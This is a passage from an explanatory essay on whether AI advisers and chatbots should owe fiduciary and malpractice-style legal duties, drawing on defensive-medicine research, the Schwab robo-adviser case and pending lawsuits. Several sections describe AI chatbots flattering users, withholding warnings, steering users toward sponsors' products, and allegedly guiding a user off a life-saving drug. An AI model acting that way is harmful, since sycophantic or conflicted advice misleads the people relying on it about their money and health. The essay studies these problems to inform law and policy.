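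Balkin thought each company's duties should depend on the service it offers and on how much trust and dependence it encourages, so he did not want to treat Facebook like a psychotherapist. His proposal was appealing partly because of how it dealt with the First Amendment, which limits how far American governments can regulate speech. Doctors generally have no free-speech right to reveal their patients' secrets, and Balkin argued that information fiduciaries would have no such right to reveal their users' secrets.

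In December 2018 more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill based on the idea. Khan and Pozen (2019) then criticized the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. They argued that Facebook's directors already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, and that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. Introducing a symposium on the essay, they wrote that a company whose only paying customers are advertisers has little economic incentive to put users first. They also doubted the comparison with doctors, because Facebook gives people access to a network rather than an expert's judgement about their case. They feared that a weak duty would distract lawmakers from the company's business model and market power.

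Tuch replied in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that directors must pursue profit within the law. If the law required a company to put users first, directors who deliberately ignored that requirement could be liable to the shareholders too, however much money they made. Investment firms already owe duties to clients while their directors owe duties to shareholders, and Tuch found no sign that courts or regulators had seen a conflict between the two.

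Tuch has the stronger legal argument, but a company that profits from acting against its users will still look for the narrowest reading of its duty. The annuity research suggests that a duty can bring modest gains even when the business model stays the same, since the brokers in it still earned commissions.

### Why AI advisers may fit better

In April 2026, Marks's *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* gave a different reason why the proposal never took hold. It argued that digital platforms lack three things fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, a meaningful handover of responsibility by the client, and a vulnerability that comes from trust. For example, people looking at their friends' photographs on Facebook have not asked the company to decide anything for them.

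A woman who asks an AI adviser whether to move her retirement savings has a definite purpose, relies on the adviser's judgement and can't easily check it. Companies encourage this reliance by marketing AI systems as advisers and therapists. These differences answer Khan and Pozen's point about expertise. Many users also pay for their chatbots, which partly answers the point about revenue, but advertising brings back the conflict of interest.

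Under Marks's approach, a court would look at how a company markets and designs its system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how people rely on it. The system's own words could create the duty. If a chatbot tells a user to think of it as her financial planner, the business that deployed it may acquire unintended obligations. But that business would owe only what the system had in effect undertaken to do, not every obligation of a human planner.

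### The proposals for AI

Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, and AI systems don't have intentions as people do. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that companies could use this to escape liability. They propose that courts presume an AI system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and hold the people who build and use it to an objective standard. A company that uses AI to do a fiduciary's work would have to meet the same high standard as a human fiduciary, so that it couldn't lower its obligations by replacing its staff with software.

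Most recently, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published in August, proposed a duty of loyalty for AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions. Both the developer that trains the model and the deployer that offers the agent to users would have to

- disclose referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the agent,
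- keep the agent from steering users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm them,
- use the data it gathers only for the user's task, unless the user gives informed consent to something else, and
- get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

The duty would start in sectors such as finance and healthcare. It would follow the model of the 1974 retirement law, which makes a firm a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions.

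Marks thinks courts could begin imposing such a duty now, because they have long recognised new fiduciary relationships case by case. Genasci Smith and colleagues think Congress or a regulator must act, because agency law requires the client to control the agent, and users don't control AI developers. That objection may not defeat Marks's approach, since patients don't control their doctors either. Still, the Fifth Circuit's reluctance to treat most brokers as fiduciaries suggests that some judges would hesitate over chatbots.

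Erickson treats fiduciary duty as a principle for designers as well as a legal rule, an approach he calls "fiduciary design". A chatbot whose maker takes money from payday lenders would have to disclose that when a user asks about small-business loans. It would also admit uncertainty, gently challenge a user's impulses, and put the user's well-being ahead of keeping the conversation going. The proposal addresses sycophancy more directly than the others, though Erickson does not work out which part of the duty flattery would breach.

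Only Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act has reached Congress. Warner published a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. The official record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) lists no cosponsors and shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee. It was still pending there in late July, when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described it. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

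The June text, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), covers software that a user authorises to act for them on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers. Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator. An agent could not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause reasonably foreseeable harm or depart from the user's directions and reasonable expectations. It would also have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. The ban on self-dealing has a gap, because it applies to conduct that benefits the agent, which the draft defines as software, and software has no income. A court would probably read the ban to include the company, though the draft does not say so.

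| Proposal | Who would owe the duty | Would it cover a chatbot that only gives advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin | People and companies that use AI | Yes, if it does a fiduciary's work |
| Marks | The deployer | Yes, depending on how it presents itself and how people rely on it |
| Genasci Smith and colleagues | The developer and the deployer | Probably not, unless it also acts for the user |
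| Erickson | Companies that design and deploy the system | Yes, if it behaves like a personal adviser |
| AI AGENT Act, June draft | The agent and, in effect, its provider | No, unless it also acts for the user on a large platform |

A chatbot that persuades someone to buy a bad fund can do as much harm as an agent that places the order. The narrower proposals make it unnecessary to decide when a conversation has become a relationship of trust, but they don't cover most of what people now use AI advisers for.

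### Automated investment advisers already owe the duty

Robo-advisers are online services that use algorithms to give investment advice, often with little human involvement. The SEC (2017) confirmed that, as registered investment advisers, they have the same fiduciary obligations as other registered advisers. A company can therefore owe a fiduciary duty for advice its software gives, whether or not the software itself can be loyal.

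The best-known enforcement case concerned Charles Schwab's robo-adviser. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Brings Robo-Adviser Case Against Charles Schwab* (2022) explains that the service charged no advisory fee but required clients to keep a set share of their money in cash. Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid. Suppose a client who thought the service was free invested $50,000, with 10% held in cash. If the bank lent that cash at 3% and paid the client 0.5%, Schwab would earn $125 a year.

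According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash their portfolios held. Its own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would earn clients less without lowering their risk. Three Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million (about $52 million in profits and interest plus a $135 million penalty) without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

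The SEC could compare what Schwab told its clients with what Schwab knew and how it made money, without having to prove intent on the algorithm's part. A regulator could do the same with a free chatbot whose maker earns money from its recommendations. But the charges were about misleading clients, so the case does not settle whether the same portfolios would have been lawful if Schwab had explained them clearly. The charges also came more than three years after the period they covered.

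It is unclear whether a general-purpose chatbot that gives investment advice falls under the same law. In early 2026 Brian Daly, director of the SEC's investment management division, listed as one open question whether an AI model would "require registration as an investment adviser", according to Mondaq's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation and Industry Dialogue*.

Firms that are already registered keep their duties when they use AI, but a human adviser may be able to do little to fulfil them. *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an essay from the law firm ZwillGen, describes a hypothetical adviser who nominally supervises 10,000 clients whose accounts an AI system manages. That adviser could give each client 12 minutes a year, assuming 2,000 working hours.

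### When does flattery breach loyalty?

Suppose three companies each run a chatbot that encourages the sixty-year-old to move her retirement savings into the technology fund, and each owes her a full fiduciary duty. The fund's manager pays the first company for every customer it sends. The second has found that people who hear what they want to hear keep their subscriptions. The third trained its chatbot on users' ratings because it believed that people rate good advice highly.

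The company with the sponsor has breached its duty of loyalty, unless the woman knew about the payment and agreed to it. This would be a breach even if she lost no money. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who trades shares using a client's information, which is a breach whether or not the client suffers. A court could examine the contract with the fund manager and have an expert test the chatbot without the sponsor's instructions. If the company had trained the preference into the chatbot, the expert would need to compare versions from before and after that training.

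A company would breach a duty of loyalty if it knew that one version of its chatbot gave worse advice and chose that version for the revenue. It would not be disloyal to keep subscribers by giving them clear, courteous answers. Companies protecting their subscriptions will argue that every adviser wants to keep clients and that loyalty can't forbid a business to be popular, and to that extent they are right.

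Suppose the company tests two versions of its chatbot before a release. The candid version warns users in 90% of the cases that call for a warning, and 80% of subscribers renew. The flattering version warns them in 60% of those cases, and 84% renew. With ten million subscribers paying $20 a month, the extra renewals are worth $96 million a year. If the company sees these figures and releases the flattering version to gain those renewals, it has put its own interest ahead of its users', much as if a sponsor had paid it $96 million. A breach of loyalty does not require an outside party. Marks would expressly extend the duty to cover the exploitation of users' emotional reliance.

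This breach may be easier to prove against an AI company than against a human adviser. An adviser who stays quiet to keep a client rarely writes down the reason, whereas a company that compares two versions of a chatbot is likely to have the results on file, along with messages about which to release. A court would mainly have to decide whether the company would still have chosen the flattering version if that version had brought in no extra money. That will be harder to decide if the flattering version was also faster or better at other tasks.

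The company that relied on ratings has a better defence. According to ZwillGen, the targets and incentives that developers build into a system can make it disloyal, even if they do so inadvertently. On that view, training a chatbot to win approval might itself be disloyal. But ratings are a flawed measure of what is good for the user, while renewals and time spent in the app measure what is good for the company. If the company sincerely mistook high ratings for good advice, it made an honest error, even though the system it built pleases clients. If that error counted as disloyalty, nearly every mistake in training would too, because companies hope to profit from all their products.

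A developer can still breach the duty of care. A court would ask whether a competent developer would have known that ratings reward flattery, and would have tested for it before release. A company might have had an excuse in 2020, but it would have little now, after OpenAI's public account of its April 2025 update and the experiments showing that people give sycophantic answers higher marks. OpenAI's conduct looks more like a failure of care than of loyalty, because its release tests did not cover sycophancy and nothing in its account suggests that it kept the flattery to make money.

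Flattery that begins as carelessness can become disloyalty. If the ratings company later learns that its chatbot withholds warnings, and leaves the chatbot unchanged because subscribers like it that way, the company is in the same position as the one that chose flattery to get renewals. Courts would therefore need to know when the company found out as well as what it did. The June draft of the AI AGENT Act would require records of what an agent does for each user, but not of why the company trained it as it did.

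A rule that depends on what a company knows also gives companies a reason not to find out. Ayres and Balkin's presumption about foreseeable consequences would help, because a company could not defend itself by saying it never ran the test. At the least, failing to test would count as poor care.

Whether a company counts as a fiduciary affects what it has to pay. A disloyal fiduciary may have to give up its profits even if the client can't prove a loss, whereas a claim for poor care usually requires proof of harm. Few people could show that flattery cost them a particular sum, and many would never suspect it. Genasci Smith and colleagues make a similar point about steering, which users can't see and which usually costs each of them little. They conclude that private lawsuits would not be enough, and want companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC.

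### Autonomy, general-purpose systems and disclaimers

A duty to act in users' interests might produce a chatbot that lectures people who want encouragement. Erickson answers that a fiduciary should behave as an adviser, not as a moral authority. If asked about vaping, for instance, it could give the requested information and mention the risks. How strongly it should resist a request would depend on how severe and likely the harm is, and whether it would affect other people.

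As with human advisers, much of the difficulty goes away if the duty covers facts and leaves aims to the user. If the woman asks the chatbot just to be supportive, it may be kind about her plans, but it may not tell her that the technology fund is safe. The June draft handles this badly because it forbids an agent both to depart from the user's directions and to cause foreseeable harm, without explaining which rule prevails when a user directs it to do something harmful.

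A chatbot that gives pension advice may also write birthday poems, which don't require a fiduciary duty. Attaching the duty to the task solves this problem in principle, but a conversation can move from one task to another. Someone who starts by talking about a parent's death may end by asking what to do with the inheritance. Existing law would miss much of this advice. The 1975 test for retirement advice, for example, would not cover a chatbot that gave someone one-time advice to move their life savings, just as it does not cover a broker who does the same.

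Companies also share control of general-purpose systems. ZwillGen suggests that each company's duties should cover the risks it controls. The developer would be responsible for flattery that its training produced, and a bank that used the model would be responsible for secretly instructing it to promote the bank's funds. The developer might share responsibility for such instructions if it knew about them and did nothing.

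Companies can also try to avoid the duty by stating in their terms of service that the chatbot is not a professional adviser. Solove quotes the legal scholar Nita Farahany, who warns that people are transferring their trust to "systems that explicitly refuse accountability". Marks would not let standard terms cancel the duty, and the June draft would bar users from waiving it by any form of consent. The draft's ban is stricter than ordinary fiduciary law, in which a client who understands a conflict can often accept it. It protects people who never read the terms, but it could stop someone from knowingly choosing a free adviser that earns commissions.

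A disclaimer deserves weight if the chatbot acts consistently with it, for example by explaining how funds work and declining to pick one, but very little if the chatbot asks the woman's age and savings and then recommends a fund by name. Consent is an even weaker defence when the problem is flattery. The woman can discount the advice if she understands that a fund manager pays the company. But people can't knowingly accept a bias they don't notice, and many participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described sycophantic answers as objective or fair.

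## Do malpractice suits improve advice or only make it defensive?

Malpractice liability should make advisers more careful, because careless advice can cost them money. Most research on whether it has this effect has studied American doctors. It suggests that the threat of a suit leads doctors to order somewhat more care, but that this improves patients' health little on average. The threat also gives doctors a reason besides pleasing the patient to grant a patient's requests.

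### What a patient has to prove

Suppose a man with ordinary back pain asks for a scan. His doctor examines him, finds no warning signs and refuses. Eight months later another doctor finds a tumour on his spine. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a review partly funded by a hospital association, lists four things he would have to prove to win a malpractice case: the doctor had a duty to treat him, the doctor fell short of professional standards, that failure caused an injury, and a court can award money for the injury.

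The effect of malpractice suits depends heavily on what courts count as negligent. In most trades, following common practice is no defence if the practice is careless, because a whole trade can be careless. American courts in the twentieth century made an exception for doctors and let their customary practice set the legal standard. According to Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, courts did this because they doubted that juries could judge medical questions and because they trusted doctors, much as Arrow described, to put patients ahead of profit.

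Under that standard, the man with back pain will probably lose if most doctors would have refused the scan. He has a much better case if most would have ordered it, even when research shows such scans seldom help. A doctor is therefore safest doing what other doctors do. University doctors have told Peters it was safer to "stay in the pack" with discredited treatments than to abandon them. According to one opinion in a 2017 Wisconsin case, customary care need not be proven effective.

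Custom can also protect advisers who please their clients. At the telemedicine service where most patients with respiratory infections got antibiotics, a doctor who prescribed them needlessly was doing what colleagues did. Defensive habits can become custom too. Once enough doctors order a scan to protect themselves, a doctor who doesn't order it has to explain why.

The law has been moving away from judging doctors by custom. By Peters's count, nearly half the states now compare a doctor's conduct with what a reasonable doctor would have done, and many others ignore custom in practice. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a group of lawyers and judges whose summaries of the law influence courts, adopted a standard based on what similar clinicians regard as competent. It allows juries to find in some cases that a common practice was not good enough. States are free to ignore the standard,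 and according to the institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

### Doing too much and avoiding risk

A doctor practicing defensively may order tests, treatments and referrals that the patient doesn't need, or avoid the patients and procedures most likely to lead to a suit. Needless tests waste money and sometimes cause harm, for instance through radiation. Avoidance can leave the sickest patients without a surgeon.

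Many doctors say they order unnecessary tests or avoid some patients for fear of being sued. In May 2003 Studdert and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties that attract many lawsuits, including obstetrics and neurosurgery. Newswise's *Defensive Medicine Widespread Among Physicians in Specialties at High Risk of Lawsuits* reports that 824 doctors (65%) replied and 93% of them said they practised defensively. Of those who did, 43% cited unnecessary imaging as their most recent defensive act. Over the previous three years, 42% of the doctors had restricted their practice, for example by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients who seemed likely to sue.

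These figures are a poor measure of how much care is defensive, because a doctor who orders one needless scan a month counts towards the 93% just as much as one who orders ten a day. The timing also mattered. Studdert chose Pennsylvania because several insurers had just left the state and the rest had raised their premiums sharply, according to *Practicing defensive medicine not uncommon* (2005). Doctors who want limits on lawsuits also have a reason to blame lawsuits for their tests.

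Even an honest doctor may not know why they ordered a test. In a German survey of general practitioners, *The influence of fears of perceived legal consequences on general practitioners' practice*, 38% said that legal protection was often a reason for acting defensively. Other frequent reasons were worry about missing a serious illness (35%), lack of time to talk the patient out of it (34%) and pressure from the patient (28%). Doctors would still have these reasons if nobody could sue. The review *Defensive Medicine* cites an estimate that only 2.9% of the cost of hospital care is purely defensive, with another 10.1% partly so.

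The same review describes a study in which defensive spending seemed to protect doctors from malpractice claims. Doctors whose patients' hospital stays cost an average of $39,379 faced a 0.3% chance of a claim each year, against 1.5% for those whose patients' stays cost $19,725. But the doctors who spent more may have faced fewer claims because they were more thorough or better at talking to patients, rather than because of the spending itself.

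Avoidance is harder to measure because turning a patient away leaves no billing record, so researchers have looked at where doctors choose to work. According to Newswise, Kessler and colleagues found that limits on malpractice awards raised a state's supply of doctors by 3.3% within three years. Courtemanche and Garuccio mention a study that found an increase in the supply of doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits but not in low-risk ones, as one would expect if doctors were avoiding legal risk.

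### What doctors do when the threat recedes

To measure how liability affects treatment, researchers need to compare otherwise similar doctors who face more and less of it. They can do this in the United States because, from the 1980s, many states limited what patients could win, often by capping damages for pain and suffering.

In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Kessler and McClellan studied all elderly Medicare patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Reforms that directly reduced doctors' liability lowered spending on these patients by 5 to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. The savings were larger for patients with less severe heart disease, whose doctors presumably had more discretion. According to *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the extra treatment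 doctors gave under stronger legal pressure cost more than $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year.

The comparison between states is imperfect because states may change their laws for reasons connected with how their doctors behave. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes a cleaner comparison that Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found in the US military's health system. Active-duty soldiers could not sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but could sue if a civilian hospital treated them. Their families and retired soldiers could sue in either place.

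Simply comparing soldiers on and off base would mix the effect of immunity from lawsuits with every other difference between military and civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber used the other patients to remove those differences:

Suppose a soldier's hospital stay costs $9,000 on base and $10,000 off base, while a family member's costs $9,500 on base and $10,000 off base. Base hospitals are $500 cheaper even for family members, who can sue, so only the other $500 of the soldier's saving, or 5% of the off-base cost, comes from immunity.

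The actual estimate, from 2003 to 2013 records of a system with nearly 12 million beneficiaries, was also about 5% of inpatient spending. Most of the difference came from diagnostic testing, which was 22% lower for patients who could not sue. Frakes and Gruber got a similar overall result by studying what happened when some base hospitals closed and soldiers were treated where they could sue. They found no sign that immunity led to more deaths or readmissions, though they did not consider this conclusive. Doctors elsewhere might respond differently, because soldiers are healthier than most patients and military doctors are more often salaried than paid for each test.

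Later studies of damage caps are less consistent. Courtemanche and Garuccio review more than 100 findings and conclude that caps usually reduce treatment outside obstetrics without making patients worse off. But they find no clear effect on testing, supposedly the typical defensive act, and in one study caps increased spending on scans and laboratory tests.

The most likely reason for the difference is that a cap is a much weaker change than immunity. Insurance usually pays the award, and a doctor in a state with a cap can still face years of defending a lawsuit, along with stress and damage to their reputation. If that is what doctors fear, limiting the award will do little to stop them ordering tests.

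### What defensive practice costs

*National Costs Of The Medical Liability System* (Mello, Chandra and colleagues, 2010) estimated that the American medical liability system cost $55.6 billion a year in 2008 dollars, or 2.4% of health spending. According to *Defensive medicine through the lens of the managerial perspective*, defensive practice accounted for $45.6 billion of that, or about 2% of health spending.

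Both sides of the American argument over malpractice suits could use the 5% figure. In the Commonwealth Fund's *Medical Liability Costs Estimated at $55.6 Billion Annually*, one of the researchers says that defensive medicine is "not trivial" but that significant savings are unlikely. In *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, Gruber draws a similar lesson from the military hospitals, saying that the effect on national spending is limited. Saving even the full 5% would require abolishing the right to sue, and patients injured by their doctors would then get nothing.

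### Does the threat of a suit improve care?

The extra cost might be worth paying if liability made doctors more careful. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes, Blumenkranz and Studdert, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and mostly found no link between the risk of a suit and the quality of care. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a link.

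*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review, argues that the review's method may have hidden real effects. Doctors often don't know their state's law or notice when it changes, so a study of a subtle reform may find no effect because doctors were unaware of it. The objection is fair, but it also suggests that much of malpractice law is too obscure to influence doctors' behavior.

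Lawsuits are also a poor signal of bad care. Medical Economics, a magazine for doctors, reports that only about one in 50 negligent injuries leads to a claim. Careful doctors can also be sued after a bad outcome. Patients who sue lose about 80% of trials, though few claims reach trial and about a third end in a settlement, according to gutsandgrowth's *Fewer Malpractice Cases Per National Practioner Data Bank* (2022).

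Hospitals may learn more from claims than doctors do. The Incidental Economist's *How malpractice suits might be a (small) quality-improvement tool* discusses a study in which hospital risk managers said they learned of problems on their wards from claims. The risk managers may have overrated their own usefulness, but a hospital sees many more claims than a single doctor does, so it can look for patterns.

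There is better evidence that the legal standard itself matters. Some states used to judge doctors by the customary practice in their area, which protected doctors who gave poor care if others nearby did too. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) examines what happened when states replaced local custom with a national standard. Measures of quality improved, and Courtemanche and Garuccio note that the gains, including fewer preventable complications in childbirth, came in areas where care had been worse. Capping damages had no such effect in either direction. Doctors seem to have responded more to the standard of care the law required than to how much a patient could win.

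The main evidence that the threat of paying damages can restrain doctors also comes from childbirth. Currie and MacLeod (2008), in *First Do No Harm?*, examined millions of American births between 1989 and 2001. Under a rule called joint and several liability, a patient injured by both a doctor and a hospital can collect the whole award from either, and may well choose the hospital because it has more money. When states limited this rule, leaving doctors to pay more of their own share, doctors performed fewer procedures and mothers had fewer complications. When states capped damages, which reduced what doctors could lose, procedures and complications both rose.

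Defensive practice would predict the opposite, since many doctors say they perform caesarean sections to avoid lawsuits. Frakes and Gruber later found that caesareans were also more common among military patients who could not sue. One explanation is that liability discourages needless care that can cause an injury to sue over, such as surgery, but encourages needless care that rarely does, such as scans. This doesn't fit every finding, because damage caps also reduced some heart procedures, which can cause injuries too. The rest of the research on births is also divided. Courtemanche and Garuccio count ten findings that liability reforms reduced procedures such as caesareans, ten that reforms increased them and 30 that show no clear effect.

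### When the patient asks for the scan

A doctor who orders a needless test to avoid a lawsuit is putting their own interest ahead of the patient's, which makes defensive practice a kind of conflicted loyalty. Often it also pleases the patient. The doctor in the back pain example faces these possibilities:

| The doctor's choice | If nothing serious is wrong | If there is a hidden tumour |
|---|---|---|
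| Order the scan | The patient is reassured and probably grateful | The doctor finds the tumour early |
| Refuse the scan | The patient may complain or give a low rating | The patient may sue |

Ordering the scan is better for the doctor in both cases, so the rarity of such tumours hardly matters to the doctor, though it matters a good deal to patients as a group. If one patient in 5,000 has a tumour that only a scan would find, the other 4,999 get a scan that can't help them, and some will have further tests or even surgery for a harmless abnormality. Those patients seldom sue and are more likely to thank the doctor for being thorough.

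A doctor may order a scan both for legal protection and to avoid a complaint or a poor rating, so removing only one of these motives may change nothing. The same may be true of an adviser who earns a commission on a fund the client already wants.

Doctors can't always separate the wish to please a patient from the fear of a lawsuit. In *Practicing defensive medicine not uncommon*, Studdert says that patients' requests alone would probably not make doctors order needless tests, but that the distinction is "a little blurry" because a request can make the doctor think of a lawsuit.

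In *Does patient behaviour drive physicians to practice defensive medicine?*, Daniels and Marneffe (2023) tested how a patient's manner affects treatment. They showed 85 Belgian obstetricians, gynaecologists and orthopaedic specialists videos of four consultations. A randomly chosen half saw patients who asked neutral questions. The other half saw the same patients, with the same symptoms, express distrust and ask for guarantees. One pregnant woman, for example, wanted a promise that her baby would not be short of oxygen.

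The specialists saw a high risk of legal trouble in 72% of consultations with the distrustful patients and 27% with the others. They chose treatment that an expert panel considered unnecessary, such as a caesarean or an extra scan, in 39% of consultations with the distrustful patients and 30% with the others. After adjustment for the case and the doctor, the gap in unnecessary treatment was 11 percentage points. Patients who demand guarantees in the hope of making their doctor more careful may end up having an operation they don't need.

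Daniels and Marneffe attribute the gap to fear of lawsuits because, when they adjusted for how likely each specialist thought a lawsuit was, it shrank to between four and six points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. But they randomly assigned the patients' manner, not the specialists' fears. The specialists also found the distrustful patients much more anxious, so some may have chosen a scan to calm them. And the specialists reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do in their own clinics.

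Doctors prescribe antibiotics from the same mixture of motives. *Do doctors prescribe antibiotics out of fear of malpractice?* (Panthöfer 2022) found that American doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics after their states reduced malpractice pressure. The 2016 version estimated a 6% fall after a cap on damages for pain and suffering. There was little change in hospital stays that timely antibiotics might have prevented, which suggests that the prescriptions doctors stopped writing were mostly unnecessary. The drop is small compared with the differences between doctors at the telemedicine service, so fear of lawsuits probably explains only a little of the overprescribing.

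That fear may also be misplaced. Relias Media's *Analysis Reveals Med/Mal Risks for Antibiotics Administered in ED* describes 767 lawsuits over antibiotics between 2007 and 2016, in which patients complained more often about an antibiotic they had received than about one withheld or delayed. Doctors may prescribe antibiotics more often than they refuse them, so the count doesn't prove that refusing is safer. But it doesn't support the belief that prescribing is the cautious choice either.

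### Do openness and apology prevent suits?

If distrust makes doctors expect lawsuits, a doctor who explains a refusal well might be less likely to be sued, though there is little direct evidence for this. The number of paid malpractice claims against American doctors fell by 75% over about 20 years. Studdert and Hall, whose article gutsandgrowth summarises, suggest that greater openness about medical errors may have made patients less inclined to sue. They also mention legal reforms from the same period, which could account for much of the fall.

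Many American states have tried to encourage apologies by stopping patients from using them as evidence in court. *Medical Malpractice*, a policy statement from AARP, the organisation for older Americans, calls the effect of such laws unclear and notes that at least one review found they increased the risk of liability. Few negligent injuries lead to a claim, perhaps partly because many patients never learn that anyone made a mistake. A doctor who apologises may therefore calm some patients who would have sued, but also prompt claims from patients who would not otherwise have known about the mistake.

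### Lawyers and auditors

Lawyers can protect themselves by hedging, much as doctors can by ordering scans. Peters notes that the law generally measures lawyers, too, against normal professional practice. Suppose an employer asks whether she can safely dismiss someone, and her lawyer thinks there is a 90% chance that she would win any case. A defensive lawyer would leave out that estimate and write that the outcome depends on the facts and that litigation always carries risk. Nobody can prove that answer wrong, but the employer can't tell from it whether her risk is 10% or 50%, which is what she was paying to find out.

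Clients tend to dislike hedging. In Moore's weight-guessing experiment, they preferred advisers who sounded sure. A lawyer can please the client and still guard against a malpractice suit by sounding confident in the meeting and cautious in the letter, since a court is more likely to see the letter.

Auditors, who check companies' accounts, find it harder than doctors to please the client and avoid being sued at the same time. The company's managers want a clean opinion, but investors who rely on it may be able to sue if the accounts turn out to be false. An auditor who adds a warning is safer from such suits but may lose the client. Liability therefore works against client-pleasing in auditing, whereas a doctor is tempted to please the same patient who might sue.

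## Would legal liability make AI advice sounder?

Patients can sue a doctor over careless advice, and many people who say a chatbot harmed them now sue the company behind it. Liability gives AI companies a good reason to prevent injuries that a court can trace to a chatbot, such as a death after dangerous medical advice. It gives them much less reason to prevent everyday flattery, which usually leads people to lose money or a friendship and leaves them pleased with the answer.

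### Careless service or defective product?

In late October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT planned a schedule for her to stop taking the drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. According to the complaint, she cut her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reported that no court had tested the claim that this contributed to her death.

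To win such a case for negligence, a family must prove a duty of care, a failure to meet it and resulting harm, much as in a malpractice case. But it is less clear whom the court should compare the company with. *Governing A.I.’s Professional Advice* proposes starting from the rules that already bind human professionals. Under that approach, a court might ask what a competent doctor would have told her. A court that saw ChatGPT as ordinary software would ask how a careful developer would have tested it.

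The family could also argue that the chatbot is a defective product. They would have to prove that the design was unsafe or the warnings inadequate, and that this caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. In many American states they would also need to show that a safer design was practical. Some courts ask instead whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect.

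| | Negligence | Product defect |
|---|---|---|
| What the user must criticise | The company's conduct | The chatbot's design or warnings |
| Typical evidence | The company skipped a test that a careful developer would have run | A safer version was practical, or users could not have expected the danger |
| Can the company win by showing it was careful? | Yes | Not in principle |
| Can the user recover savings lost on a bad investment? | Sometimes, mainly from professional advisers | Usually not |

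Plaintiffs often argue both negligence and strict liability. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint filed in San Francisco, lists negligence alongside strict liability for defective design and failure to warn.

Neither product liability nor negligence law suits the case of the sixty-year-old who loses her retirement savings in the technology fund. Product liability mainly covers injuries and damaged property. Negligence law sometimes covers purely financial losses, but usually when the adviser was a professional or had otherwise taken on responsibility for the client's decision. A chatbot's provider will deny that responsibility in its terms of service.

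### Is a chatbot's answer part of the product?

Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, so a reader can't usually sue a publisher for a defective book. The best-known ruling on chatbots came in a case against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life. Character.AI argued that its chatbot was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

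In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let most of the case go ahead. It treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for her complaints about the ideas it expressed. The court also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment.

Sycophancy is hard to place on either side of that line. Users see it only as words, but it comes from training and appears as a tendency across thousands of conversations. A single wrong answer about a drug looks like content, but a system that gives in whenever users press it looks more like a product with a defect, such as a car that pulls to the left. The lawyers suing OpenAI in California have taken this second view. Their petition, attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026),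 lists "heightened sycophancy" among the product's features, along with a memory that stores intimate details.

In suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

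### When the user asked for the answer and liked it

A flattered user has trouble proving causation, because flattering advice endorses what the user already wanted. The woman with the retirement savings was excited about the technology fund before she asked, so the company can argue that she would have bought it anyway.

Cheng and colleagues' experiment on quarrels shows how much this matters. About half of the people who read agreeable replies failed to apologise or admit fault, compared with a quarter of those who read critical ones. Suppose criticism put nobody off apologising. Then of every 100 people who read agreeable replies, 50 did not apologise, and 25 of those would have done so after a critical reply. The chance that agreement made the difference for any one of the 50 is

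(50 − 25) / 50 = 50%

Civil courts usually require a claimant to show a probability above 50% that the defendant's conduct caused the harm. If failing to apologise were an injury, all 50 people could sue and lose, even though the agreeable replies had caused half of the failures.

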